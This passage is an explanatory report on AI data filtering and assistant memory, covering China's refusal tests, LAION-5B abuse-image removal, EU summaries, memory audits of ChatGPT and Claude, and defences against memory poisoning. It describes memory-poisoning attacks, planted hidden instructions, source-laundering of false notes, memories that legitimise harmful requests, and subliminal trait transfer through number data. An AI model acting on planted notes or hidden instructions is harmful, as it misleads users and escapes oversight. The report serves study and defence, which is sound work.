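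To test this, the company prepares at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second set must include questions on subjects that a cautious developer would most want to avoid: China's political system, beliefs, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company then tests the model on at least 300 questions from each set. If it uses 300, the model must refuse at least 285 from the first set and no more than 15 from the second.

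This is a limit on false positives, which the other rules and laws in this report mostly lack. But it has gaps. The company writes the questions, so it can choose easy ones. A reply counts as an answer even if it leaves out whatever the authorities dislike. A model built for one field may skip subjects outside that field, but its developer then has to add them to the questions the model refuses.

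The limit also applies only to answers, and the standard does not restrict how much acceptable text a company may delete from its training data. The easiest way to comply is therefore to delete anything doubtful. A company that removed every page about Chinese politics would find the 4,000-item check easier to pass, and its model could still answer the permitted questions using a few approved texts.

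Alibaba objected to this emphasis on training data. In an April 2024 article quoted by Bit Wise, the company accepted three "red lines" (national security, personal information and trade secrets) but asked for a more open attitude to everything else. It wanted fewer controls on training data and more on a model's output. In a separate paper, Alibaba argued that much of the risk comes from users who deliberately provoke a model.

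Alibaba has a commercial interest in looser rules, since Chinese developers struggle to find enough good text. But the 4chan experiment partly supports its position, at least for abusive text. Its argument is weaker for specific facts, so a government that wants to keep them out of a model has good reason to prefer controls on the training data.

### Do safety methods equip censors?

Chinese companies use the same keyword lists, classifiers and samples to filter both terrorist content and content that damages the national image. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, Ball and Hackemann (2026) see this as a general problem, because alignment methods (techniques for making a model behave as people intend) work for whoever decides what the model should do. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from describing the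 Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989.

Ball and Hackemann write that changing the hidden instructions a company gives a finished model costs almost nothing but leaves the model's knowledge intact. Of the methods they compare, filtering the training data has the deepest effect, but it takes great resources and expertise. They cite reports that Chinese companies begin by removing "problematic" information from their data, and that the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training.

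The effects can also reach Western models, which have shown signs of self-censorship when people write to them in simplified Chinese. Their developers may never have intended this. The government had already censored the Chinese text available to them, so the models learned from what was left.

Despite this argument, Ball and Hackemann do not oppose alignment research. They point to suicides that reports have linked to badly aligned chatbots, and to the help that a model without safeguards could give terrorists. They also discuss the reply that censors have other tools, since a government can ban a foreign model, as China has done. This is true, but people notice a ban, and they may never notice that information is missing from a model.

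A better reply is that a filter becomes censorship because of the subjects it forbids and the lack of appeal, whatever method it uses. Censors used blocklists long before language models existed. A democracy could run the 4,000-item check against a short, public list of crimes and let people whose writing the filter removed complain to the courts. This reply defends the methods, but it helps little where one government controls both the list and the courts. There, two of Ball and Hackemann's proposals matter more: a choice of competing models, and tests for missing information that outsiders can run without the developer's help.

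Research that improves classifiers also makes censorship more precise. But filtering training data is probably less effective against famous events than against weapons knowledge, because countless pages in many languages describe an event like Tiananmen. Ball and Hackemann cite a case in which journalists watched a Chinese model, Yi-large, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. Evidently the training filter had not removed the criticism and a later check caught it.

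### Known images and the LAION-5B dataset

A filter for sexual images of children can avoid most arguments about definitions. These images are illegal in most countries, and child-protection organisations keep lists of hashes, which are short codes computed from the image files they have already identified. A developer computes the hash of every image in a collection and removes any image whose hash is on a list, without needing to look at it.

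An ordinary cryptographic hash changes completely if someone alters a single pixel, so it finds only exact copies. A perceptual hash, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, stays similar when someone resizes or slightly edits the image. Neither can find an image that nobody has reported, because it isn't on the list.

LAION-5B was a public collection of some 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. LAION, the non-profit group that compiled it, had filtered it for illegal content before release, but the filter missed some suspicious images. David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory recalled in Tech Policy Press' *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the person who noticed them could not get anyone to act and then contacted his team.

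Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reports that the team found many hundreds of known abuse images in LAION's dataset by matching hashes. The researchers found new candidates by using classifiers and searching for similar images, and outside organisations verified them. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023.

The organisation then compared the dataset with about 16 million hashes from two child-protection groups and further hashes from Thiel. LAION (2024) reports that it removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Thiel had reported as leading to confirmed or likely abuse images. Many of the other links probably no longer worked. LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound and says it refutes higher estimates, but the figure covers only images on the lists as of July 2024. The number of unlisted images remains unknown.

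LAION concluded that the available filters were not reliable enough by themselves and recommended adding hash lists. It also used a filter to back up the lists, removing every image that a classifier scored above 0.95 for unsafe content if the caption also contained suspicious words. This removed about 65 million links, or roughly 29,000 for every link that matched a hash. Almost all of them must have led to something other than known abuse images, but very low precision is easy to justify for this kind of harm.

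A percentage limit would have been useless here because the 2,236 links made up only 0.000038% of the dataset. A random sample of 4,000 items would have had about a 1 in 650 chance of including even one. China's sampling rule suits material that does harm in large amounts, such as everyday abuse, but a hash list is better when each item matters.

Cleaning the dataset did not change the models already trained on it. When the cleaned version came out in August 2024, Thiel called for withdrawing the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An older version of Stable Diffusion, popular for making explicit images, had stayed on a public website until that week.

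### Europe's template

The European Union asks developers to describe their filters but sets no limit on how much harmful data the filters may miss. Its AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of the training data, using the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

In the part of the form on removing illegal content, developers give a "general description of measures taken", such as blocklists, keywords and classifiers, but do not have to reveal trade secrets. The European Commission calls such measures advisable when the data is likely to include illegal material, especially child abuse images, terrorist content or unauthorised copies of protected works. The form doesn't cover how much material a filter removed, how much it missed, or how anyone checked.

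The European test, "illegal", is narrower than China's "illegal and unhealthy", and European courts can rule on what it means. The European form also lets the public read a summary of what a company says it did. China's standard does not, since companies send their keyword lists and test questions to the authorities.

Companies were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched exhaustively and found only five summaries by 12 January 2026. On 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027. The website *GPAI Training Transparency*, run by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that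 appear to lack one.

Many of the summaries reveal little about filtering. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticises Microsoft for writing that it "may use" certain measures against illegal content, which leaves open whether it did. The section on illegal content in xAI's summary for its chatbot Grok did not mention child abuse images or any relevant measure.

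The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness. Some small developers of open models score A or A+ on both, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta mostly get Cs and Ds. The grades measure only the summaries, so a company with an excellent filter and a vague summary would still score badly. DeepSeek, which helped to draft the Chinese standard, received a D+ on both for its V4 model. Under the Chinese standard, DeepSeek should measure what share of a random sample is unacceptable, but it does not have to report that figure on the European form.

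## What ChatGPT and Claude may remember about a user

The European form covers only training data. Companies write their own rules, within data protection law, for the notes an assistant keeps about each user. Most of the facts in these notes are true and inoffensive, and many are useful, so a filter for harmful text would let them through. But the user, or anyone else the notes describe, may not want a company to keep them.

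### How an assistant writes a note

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) traced how ChatGPT creates saved memories, using data that people had exported from their accounts. When a user mentions something that may be useful later, the model calls a tool named "bio" and passes it a short note. For example, it saved "User likes Nirvana" after a user had only asked for bands like Nirvana. Evidence cited in *PersistBench* (2026) suggests that assistants usually add a fixed set of these notes to the start of every new conversation, whatever its topic.

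In June 2026, OpenAI began to replace this system. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many past conversations and keeps the resulting memories up to date. After a trip, for example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". Users can read and correct a summary, but OpenAI says the summary may leave out some of what ChatGPT can use.

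Claude used to summarise a user's chats once a day. Since August 2026 it has saved individual topics as separate notes during the chat, and the user can open, edit or delete each note.

### What the companies allow

Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* introduced three levels of protection in August 2026. Claude saves everyday matters by default, including the user's job, projects and preferences. It saves sensitive topics, such as health or religion, only if the user turns on a setting. It never saves certain information, even when the user asks. In August, this meant government ID numbers, criminal history, immigration status and anything that breaks Anthropic's usage policy. By November, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* also listed financial account numbers.

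The first time Claude declines to save something sensitive, it shows a notice that offers to turn the setting on. After that, it shows a notice each time it saves a sensitive item. Turning the setting off deletes the sensitive items already in memory, but deleting a conversation does not delete the notes made from it.

These rules apply to memory, but paying users can also have Claude search their old chats. Anthropic describes no exclusion of sensitive topics for these searches, so Claude may still find a diagnosis that it declined to save.

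OpenAI's rule for ChatGPT is shorter, and its help pages differ on it. *Your Year with ChatGPT* says ChatGPT is trained not to save sensitive information, "such as health details", unless the user explicitly asks. The main help page on memory no longer says this. In late October 2026, OpenAI warned there that sensitive information can appear in memory if users share it, and advised them to use a temporary chat for anything they didn't want ChatGPT to remember. Neither page says whether the training also applies to the new background process, which can draw on files and connected email as well as chats.

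Google puts fewer limits on what Gemini may remember. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) says that with Memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from users' chats to personalise its answers. According to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, Gemini won't save information that seems to break Google's terms or its policy on prohibited uses. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, says Google tries to keep Gemini from making unprompted assumptions about matters like health, though Gemini will discuss them if the user asks.

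For comparison, Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars companies from processing "special categories" of personal data without a specific justification, such as the person's explicit consent.

| Information | Claude's rule | European law |
|---|---|---|
| Health, race, ethnicity, religion, politics | Saves only if the user allows it | Special category |
| Gender identity | Saves only if the user allows it | Not named in Article 9 |
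| Sex life, sexual orientation, trade union membership, genetic data | Not named, though "other similar areas" may cover them | Special category |
| Criminal history | Never saves | Separate restrictions in Article 10 |
| Immigration status, government ID numbers, financial account numbers | Never saves | Not named in Article 9 |
| Names of relatives and colleagues, workplace | Saves by default | Ordinary personal data |

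Claude's strictest rules mostly protect information outside the special categories. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent harm after a leak, since a stolen ID number can help someone commit fraud and a record of immigration status could get a person deported. The special categories are meant more to prevent discrimination. ChatGPT's published rule names only health, and Google's storage rule names none of the categories.

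### A gluten allergy

Anthropic gives a gluten allergy as an example of a sensitive topic worth saving. The allergy is health data, but an assistant that forgets it can suggest a recipe that makes the user ill.

Suppose a user mentions a food allergy in March while choosing a restaurant, and in May asks for a week of dinner recipes. Under the published rules, Claude would not have saved the allergy unless the user had turned on sensitive topics. ChatGPT, if it followed its training, would have saved it only if the user had asked. Gemini with Memory on could use the old chat, so its rule gives this user the safest recipes even though it protects privacy the least of the three.

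Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) gives a real example of the benefit of memory. A nurse suggested four vaccinations to an OpenAI employee who was planning a trip. ChatGPT recommended a fifth because of laboratory results the employee had uploaded earlier, and the nurse agreed.

Claude's setting lets people choose this benefit, but one switch covers every sensitive topic. A user who wants Claude to save an allergy must also let it save notes on religion and politics, then watch the notices and delete any unwanted notes. Separate switches would make the consent more specific. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* reports an objection to the notices from David Gewirtz of ZDNET, who doubts that repeated warnings will reassure someone who is struggling and wants help.

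Another option is to save "wants gluten-free recipes" without the medical reason. Google treats a similar request, "Always give me vegetarian recipes", as an ordinary preference, although some people are vegetarian for religious reasons. But a preference doesn't show how strictly the user needs to avoid gluten. Someone with an allergy may not be able to eat a salad even after picking out the croutons, which would be enough for someone who just prefers to avoid gluten.

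For recipes, the simplest solution may be for the assistant to ask about allergies whenever it plans a meal. This stores nothing and also protects users who have never mentioned an allergy. It works less well for a long medical history, which people are most tired of repeating.

After saving the allergy, the assistant still has to decide whom to tell. A restaurant needs to know, but a client the user is meeting there may not need to. *InferPriv* (2026), a test of assistants that answer messages on a user's behalf, counts a reply as a privacy violation if the recipient can infer a sensitive fact from it, even when the assistant never states the fact. By that standard, asking a hotel for a room near a dialysis clinic would reveal a kidney condition.

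### What two audits found

Two audits examined what ChatGPT had actually saved, both using data that users had exported and donated.

| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Users with memories | 65 of 80 | 766 of about 1,200 |
| Memories | 2,050 | 12,112 |
| Model that labelled them | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Saved without a request | 96% | 99.4% |
| Sensitive | 7% in a special category | 0.7% "highly sensitive" |

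Dash and colleagues recruited regular ChatGPT users, almost all from Europe and the United States. They found personal data in 28% of the memories and special-category data, mostly about health, in 7% (151 memories). Although this second share is small, 35 of the 65 users had at least one such memory.

They also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. The term is broad enough to include desires, which 73% of the psychological memories recorded. A note that someone wants to improve their diet would probably count, as would a more revealing note that a user "has a fear of failure, particularly related to making major career decisions".

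ChatGPT seems to have broken OpenAI's rule. The rule allows sensitive memories that users ask for, and Dash and colleagues don't report how many of the 151 fell under that exception, but they found only 84 requests in the whole collection. Even if all 84 had concerned special-category data, nobody would have asked for the other 67 memories. Both counts are imperfect, though. The researchers found requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "save", which could miss requests phrased differently. GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' own in only 73% of cases in a sample of 100, so the true share of special-category memories could be well above or below 7%.

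Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* covers more users and countries, including India, Brazil and Pakistan. About 65% of the memories contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. The 84 highly sensitive ones belonged to 46 users and were about things such as addiction, domestic violence and mental-health crises. Some recorded exact drugs and doses. One contained a student's database username and password, which the student had presumably typed to get help with homework.

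Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may not be fully correct. It took a few hours and cost less than $10. The post gives no figure for how often people agreed with GPT-5's labels.

The two sensitivity figures differ tenfold mainly because they are based on different definitions. Under the GDPR a mild allergy is health data, but Garimella's narrower group was for matters like an active crisis. If the 7% figure also held for Garimella's memories, about 850 of them would contain special-category data. A company could then describe the same collection as 0.7% or 7% sensitive, depending on the definition it chose.

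ChatGPT was also somewhat selective about saving sensitive information. Dash and colleagues trained models to imitate its note-taking, then had them write a note for every message that might reveal something personal. Sensitive information appeared in 32% to 35% of those notes, compared with 28% of ChatGPT's own notes. The researchers also built a tool that rewords a message before the user sends it, so that there is less to save about the user. For example, it turns "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" into a request for strategies for quitting cannabis.

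Both audits studied lists of individual notes, which is harder to do with ChatGPT's new system because users see only a summary. Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026), in *FORGETMENOT*, therefore tested what assistants revealed in conversation. In June and July 2026, they gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Replika personal details about two invented people, then questioned each assistant in new conversations. On average, the memory that users could see held about 20% fewer details than the assistants had stored. All five assistants still revealed some information after the researchers deleted everything.

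Jarin and colleagues also found a weakness in any rule that depends on the user's request. In some tests, the invented users pasted in text, such as an email or notes, that contained a phrase like "remember". This raised the storage of sensitive details by 25% for Copilot and 15% for Claude. A system that treats "remember" as consent therefore needs to check who wrote the word. The exact figures may not hold today, because the tests used only two invented people and took place before Claude's August rules.

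### People who never agreed

Garimella found 703 memories that identified someone other than the user. They belonged to 205 users, more than a quarter of those studied, and included children's names and ages, spouses' employers and the behaviour of former partners. Like the people whose details turned up in Lee Luda's data, those described had no say in whether their details were stored.

Claude's rules don't clearly protect other people either. Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude saves by default, and its first example of a sensitive topic is "your health". It doesn't say whether a neighbour's health also counts as sensitive. If the user from the first section told Claude about Dana's schizophrenia, then under a cautious reading Claude would not save the diagnosis. But if the user had turned on sensitive topics, Claude could save it with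 only the user's consent.

Google's legal explanation has the same gap. In Europe, Google relies on the user's consent for Memory. For information about other people, such as the sender of an email that Gemini summarises, it relies on "legitimate interests", which lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person. Neither ground fits Dana's diagnosis well, because the user can't consent for her and legitimate interests is not among the justifications in Article 9.

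The GDPR gives rights to whoever the data describes, including Dana, so Garimella goes a little too far in arguing that it has no clear answer for people whom a user merely mentions. But these rights are hard to use. Dana doesn't know that the note exists, and to find it the company would have to search other people's private notes for a common first name.

Removing names is the obvious precaution. *Who are you?* (2026) describes doing this for an AI system that imitates a person from an archive of their conversations. The paper notes that such archives can contain a relative's address or a friend's sexual history, and that removing names limits the system's ability to recall useful information. An assistant can record a noise complaint about "a neighbour" without a name, but it needs the name when the user asks what Dana's daughter wanted for her birthday. It could therefore keep names for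 everyday facts and leave them out of anything sensitive, although "the user's mother" identifies someone even without a name.

### Harmless notes that identify someone together

A screen that checks notes one at a time can also miss what they reveal together. Garimella gives three examples: a user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at the software company SAP, and has a wife named Maria who is pregnant with their second child. The first two would pass almost any filter.

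Berlin has about 3.7 million people. Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 40,000 of them is a senior data engineer at SAP, which is about 90 people. If one in 30 of those is expecting a second child, about three remain, and the name Maria probably identifies the right one. Anyone who obtained the file would then know that the other notes in it were about her.

GPT-5 rated 83% of the 577 users with at least three memories at medium risk of identification and 13 users at high risk. These are a model's estimates rather than the results of attempts to find people, so the 83% is weak evidence. The 13 high-risk cases are more worrying because those users' memories combined details such as a name with an address or phone number.

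To catch this, a system would have to check each new note against everything already in the file. It could then save "works in software" instead of the employer's name, or delete the city after the conversation in which it was needed. This would make some answers less useful, and the user's name and email address are usually in the account anyway. The check is therefore most valuable when information from the notes leaves the account, for instance when an assistant uses it to write to a stranger.

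### What counts as sensitive

Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, objects that OpenAI's promise about "health details" leaves unclear whether ChatGPT still saves other kinds of sensitive information and what makes something sensitive enough to exclude. Ireri argues that users can't give informed consent without knowing this, particularly when memory is on by default.

Anthropic's rules address part of this complaint, since they name several topics and let users read every note. But the list ends with "other similar areas", much as China's list of risks ends each group with a catch-all, and it is unclear whether a fear of failure or debts would count as similar to health. Claude never saves an account number, though the published rules don't settle whether it may save that a user is about to lose their home. Garimella counted financial distress as highly sensitive, but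 the GDPR does not make it a special category.

No list can settle every case, because the answer often depends on who will see the information and why. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026), a test of privacy risks that arise across several conversations, specifies the recipient and purpose of each task. It sorts details into those an answer should include, those it should leave out, and those whose inclusion is "genuinely disputed".

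Companies could still be much clearer. OpenAI advises developers who use its policy-reading classifier to define their terms and include borderline examples. Its own help page on memory neither defines "sensitive" nor gives such examples. If OpenAI published a few, such as whether ChatGPT may save a pregnancy, a debt or a friend's diagnosis, users could predict what it will keep and auditors could check whether it complies.

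### When a true memory excuses a harmful request

*When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary, true memories can make a model more willing to help with harmful requests. Even a perfect definition of "sensitive" would not cover such memories. In the paper's example, a model without memory refuses a request, but a model that has notes about the user's hiking trips takes the same request for a question about campfires and gives detailed instructions.

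The researchers call this "intent legitimation". The notes came from invented users' harmless conversations about work, hobbies and plans, and were neither false nor planted by an attacker. The researchers sent the same harmful requests to five models, first without memory and then with each of five memory systems, which supplied three notes per request. An automatic judge counted how often the models gave usable help.

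| Model | Harmful answers without memory | With memory, lowest to highest of five systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5% | 24.5% to 29.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 23.1% | 26.8% to 29.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.8% | 19.9% to 24.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.6% | 14.0% to 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 21.4% to 30.9% |

Memory made every model less safe on average. DeepSeek had the largest relative increase, 243.7%, from 9.0% to 30.9%. On requests about self-harm, DeepSeek gave harmful answers 1% of the time without memory and 20% to 40% of the time with it.

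One experiment tested whether any extra text makes a model less likely to follow its safety training by adding harmless conversations on a single theme, such as money worries, depression or loneliness. Harmful answers increased mainly for requests related to the theme and stayed level or fell for others. This supports the explanation that a relevant memory leads the model to assume an innocent reason for the request.

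Guo and colleagues also report that the type of note mattered: systems that store detailed notes did the most damage, and Mem0, which stores more abstract ones, did the least. Their figures support the Mem0 result for four of the five models, but not for GPT-4o. Storing less detail may therefore improve safety as well as privacy. However, all five models are now old, and the researchers tested them with experimental memory systems, so the size of the effect in today's ChatGPT or Claude is unknown.

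Screening notes when the assistant saves them can't prevent this, because a note about hiking is harmless at that point. In *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a survey of systems that learn from their own experience, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) distinguish permission to store information from permission to let it influence a later decision. A hiking note may properly influence a choice of boots and still have no bearing on whether a request is dangerous.

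Guo and colleagues reduced the problem by having the model check whether memories were making a harmful request look acceptable, and reconsider if so. Judging each request without the memories first, and using them only to tailor a safe answer, would be simpler, but it would ignore memories that should make an assistant more careful. A question about the maximum dose of a painkiller is usually ordinary, but it is alarming if the person recently described suicidal thoughts. A safer system would judge the request both with and without the memories and act on the more cautious result. In the painkiller example, this works only if the assistant has saved a note about the person's mental health, which Claude does not do by default.

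## False memories and hidden traits: what a content check cannot see

A true note about a hiking trip can make an assistant less careful, and a false note can look just as innocent. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, measured what false notes do to an assistant's memory. The tests used Aegis, an open-source memory system that Karunanidhi's company develops. That gave Karunanidhi a reason to favor Aegis, but most of the results reflect poorly on it.

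### What Aegis checks before it saves a note

Aegis screens each note in up to four stages and flags it if any stage objects:

1. Software checks the note's length, structure and encoding.
2. Pattern matching looks for passwords, access keys, card numbers and other personal data, much as Claude's rules forbid saving account numbers.
3. Fixed rules look for hidden instructions, which are commands planted in text that an assistant will read, such as a web page telling it to ignore its user.
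4. A language model classifies the note, but only if the note comes from an untrusted or unknown source, if several assistants will share it, or if stage 3 had flagged it without blocking it.

Karunanidhi tested the stages on two collections of attacks and on harmless sentences full of words that often appear in attacks.

| Stages in use | Recall, direct commands | Recall, commands in outside material | False positive rate |
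|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 and 2 | 0% | 62.0% | 0% |
| 1 to 3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% |
| 1 to 4 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% |

The paper's summary reports the 83% recall and the 1.5% false positive rate together, but no single version of Aegis achieved both. The full screen wrongly flagged 3.5% of the harmless sentences, still far fewer than the 42.8% that two existing detectors flagged.

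All of the 62% came from the search for secrets, because many of the attacks contained text that resembled a password or key. The rules written to catch hidden instructions added nothing on that collection. The language model from stage 4, used alone, had recall of 75.7% and 93.2%, slightly better than the full screen, with the same false positive rate. The main benefit of the earlier stages is speed, since they take a few hundred-thousandths of a second and can run on every note.

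### 360 false statements

For the main experiment, Karunanidhi used LongMemEval, a benchmark in which the answer to each question is somewhere in about 50 past chat sessions. For each of 120 questions, a language model invented a false answer and wrote three short, ordinary-sounding exchanges that stated it. One user had 20 Spotify playlists, for example, and the false exchanges gave the number as 15. The 360 false exchanges made up 1.2% of the memory.

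Aegis rejected none of the false notes. Accuracy on the questions fell from 0.850 to 0.300. The system retrieved 15 notes for each question. On average, three were false, and a false note ranked first every time.

A content check can't detect whether "You have 15 playlists" or "You have 20 playlists" is false, because both are polite, harmless and well formed. It would need the user's actual playlist count, and an assistant with access to that count wouldn't need the note. Errors about public facts are easier to catch, because a language model may be able to recognize a wrong statement about a capital city. A check can also compare a new note with older ones, but a contradiction doesn't show which note is wrong. People make new playlists, move house and change jobs, and an assistant that rejected every contradiction could never record these changes.

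The zero therefore reflects a limit of judging text by itself, and a better classifier of the same kind would probably not do much better. Write-time screening is still useful, since the same screen stopped most of the hidden instructions.

False notes can arise without an attacker. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe a study in which assistants sometimes stored a user's claim with more certainty than the user had expressed. For example, "I might be allergic to nuts" could become "The user is allergic to nuts", and a screen that checked only the finished note would miss the change.

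### Ranking notes by where they came from

When the text can't show whether a note is true, its provenance may offer a hint. Aegis gives each note a trust value based on how it arrived. The user's own conversations get 0.7, while web pages, the results of outside tools and notes from other assistants get 0. Like BlenderBot 3's scores for its users, the value describes the source and not the statement. At read time, Aegis ranks notes by a score that, leaving out terms for matters such as age, is

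score = *a* · similarity + *b* · trust

Similarity measures how closely a note matches the question. An untrusted note ranks above one of the user's own when its similarity is higher by more than 0.7*b*/*a*.

Aegis's default settings were *a* = 0.60 and *b* = 0.15, so an advantage of 0.175 was enough to overcome them. The false notes had an advantage of 0.32 because they reused the wording of the questions. The defaults therefore did almost nothing, and accuracy was 0.317 instead of 0.300. Karunanidhi admits that a short calculation would have revealed this before release.

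Changing the weights to *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.35 raised the necessary advantage to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 0.475, a little over half its level before the attack. The table shows why the stronger weight helped and what its drawback was. The similarities are invented, but the gap between the first two rows is the 0.32 from the experiment.

| Note | Similarity | Trust | Score, default weights | Score, stronger weight |
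|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, from the user | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | 0.470 |
| False answer, from a web page | 0.82 | 0 | 0.492 | 0.369 |
| Irrelevant remark, from the user | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.285 | 0.380 |

With the stronger weight, both the true answer and the irrelevant remark outrank the false answer. The remark would also outrank a true answer from a web page, so at this setting the trust value nearly bans untrusted sources.

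Karunanidhi checked this with two more versions of the memory. In one, about a fifth of the notes were harmless but came from untrusted sources, so most notes labelled untrusted weren't false. The stronger weight still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. This result overstates the benefit of the weight, because none of the harmless untrusted notes contained an answer, so hiding them only removed clutter.

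In the other version there were no false notes, but the true answers came from untrusted sources. Accuracy fell from 0.858 without the ranking to 0.0417 (5 correct answers out of 120) with it. Aegis retrieved no notes that contained an answer. In nearly all cases the assistant said it didn't know, which is better than a confident mistake but makes the memory useless.

Few real memories would depend entirely on untrusted sources. Karunanidhi expects the loss of answers to be proportional, so if a tenth of the answers came from such sources, about a tenth would disappear. The lost answers could be important. An airline's email may be the only correct record of a new departure time, and an assistant that reads email through an outside tool would give that email a trust value of 0.

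### Reserved space

Karunanidhi tried two weights, one too weak to matter and one that excluded all notes from untrusted sources. Karunanidhi argues that no weight in between would work, because attackers can raise a false note's similarity by about as much as genuine notes differ from one another. Karunanidhi instead proposes limiting how many of the retrieved notes may come from untrusted sources, while reserving some places for them. This would stop false notes from filling the list without shutting out an untrusted source that had the only answer.

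Karunanidhi has not built or tested this, and it probably wouldn't be enough. A limit of three places in 15 would have admitted all three false notes about each question. In the version with harmless untrusted notes, Aegis without the ranking already retrieved the true answer for 99% of the questions, but accuracy was still only 0.317. The assistant usually had both answers and failed to choose the right one. It might do better if it could see the source of each note, especially when two notes conflict, but the experiments did not include this.

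Any such scheme also needs reliable labels. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an attacker can disguise the source of a false statement. If an assistant summarises an untrusted page containing the statement and stores the summary as its own work, the statement gains a trusted label with its wording unchanged.

### Checking notes when they are saved and when they are read

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) presents AM-Sentry, a design that also considers what a note might make the assistant do. Torres and colleagues tested it on five memory systems in a simulated office, where an assistant handled email and a calendar. Some messages contained misleading information meant to change the assistant's later behaviour. Without a defence, the systems stored about 98% of this information, and it changed the assistant's behaviour in about 60% of cases.

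AM-Sentry has three policies for saving notes. The most lenient asks a language model whether a note is likely to be useful. The middle one has the model score a note's utility, reliability, origin and type, then calculates

usefulness = 0.6 · utility + 0.4 · reliability

risk = type · (1 − origin)

and saves the note if usefulness is above 0.4 and risk is below 0.6. Instructions score 1 for type and plain facts score 0. Origin ranges from 1 for the user to 0.2 for an untrusted email and 0 for an unknown source. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a risk of 0.8, and AM-Sentry rejects it. But a plain fact has a risk of 0 whoever sent it, so the false number of playlists would pass this policy if the model thought it useful.

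The strictest policy adds checks for contradictions, unverifiable claims and possible harm, and a second model checks for signs that someone has manipulated the first. When the assistant reads its stored notes, another filter drops any that are irrelevant, contain instructions, contradict trusted information or make unverifiable claims from an untrusted outside source.

The strictest policy let in an average of 15% of the planted notes with three of the four language models that Torres and colleagues tried, and 77% with the fourth, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B. Adding the read-time screen reduced the share of attacks that changed the assistant's behaviour to less than 12% with the first three models and to 20% with Llama, so the screen mattered most where the policy was weak. The screen reduced usefulness only slightly. On one of the memory systems, the score for recalling facts typically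 fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Ordinary detectors of hidden instructions did much worse on the same attacks, and one caught none. A ChatGPT model asked to look for such instructions caught 85% of the attacks that gave orders but only 6% of those that described false facts or made polite requests. Like the screen in the Aegis result, it mainly detected the style of a command.

AM-Sentry's success is consistent with the zero for Aegis. Many of the attacks on AM-Sentry tried to redirect messages or leak information, and a careful reader can suspect such an aim without knowing the facts, whereas a wrong number of playlists has no aim to detect. The test also didn't separately measure how often AM-Sentry hid true information that only an untrusted source could supply, the problem that ruined the stronger ranking in Aegis. Neither study's attackers adapted to the defence, so both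 defences would probably do worse against attackers who had studied them.

### A love of owls, passed on in numbers

A false note at least contains the false claim, but a harmful influence in training data may not appear in the text at all. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one language model can pick up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to those traits, an effect they called subliminal learning.

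*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the best-known experiment. A "teacher" model with an instruction saying it loved owls wrote sequences of numbers. Software discarded any output that mentioned the trait. A "student", a copy of the model without the instruction, trained on the rest. It then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

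*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strict filter removed between 23% and 38% of the number data for not fitting the required format, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the remaining examples. Cloud and colleagues also saw traits pass through computer code and worked mathematics problems. Teachers trained to behave badly in general also passed that behaviour on through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

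The numbers carry a trait because a model uses the same weights for everything it writes. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087". A preference for owls can therefore slightly change which numbers the teacher writes. When the student adjusts its weights to imitate those numbers, it picks up some of the preference.

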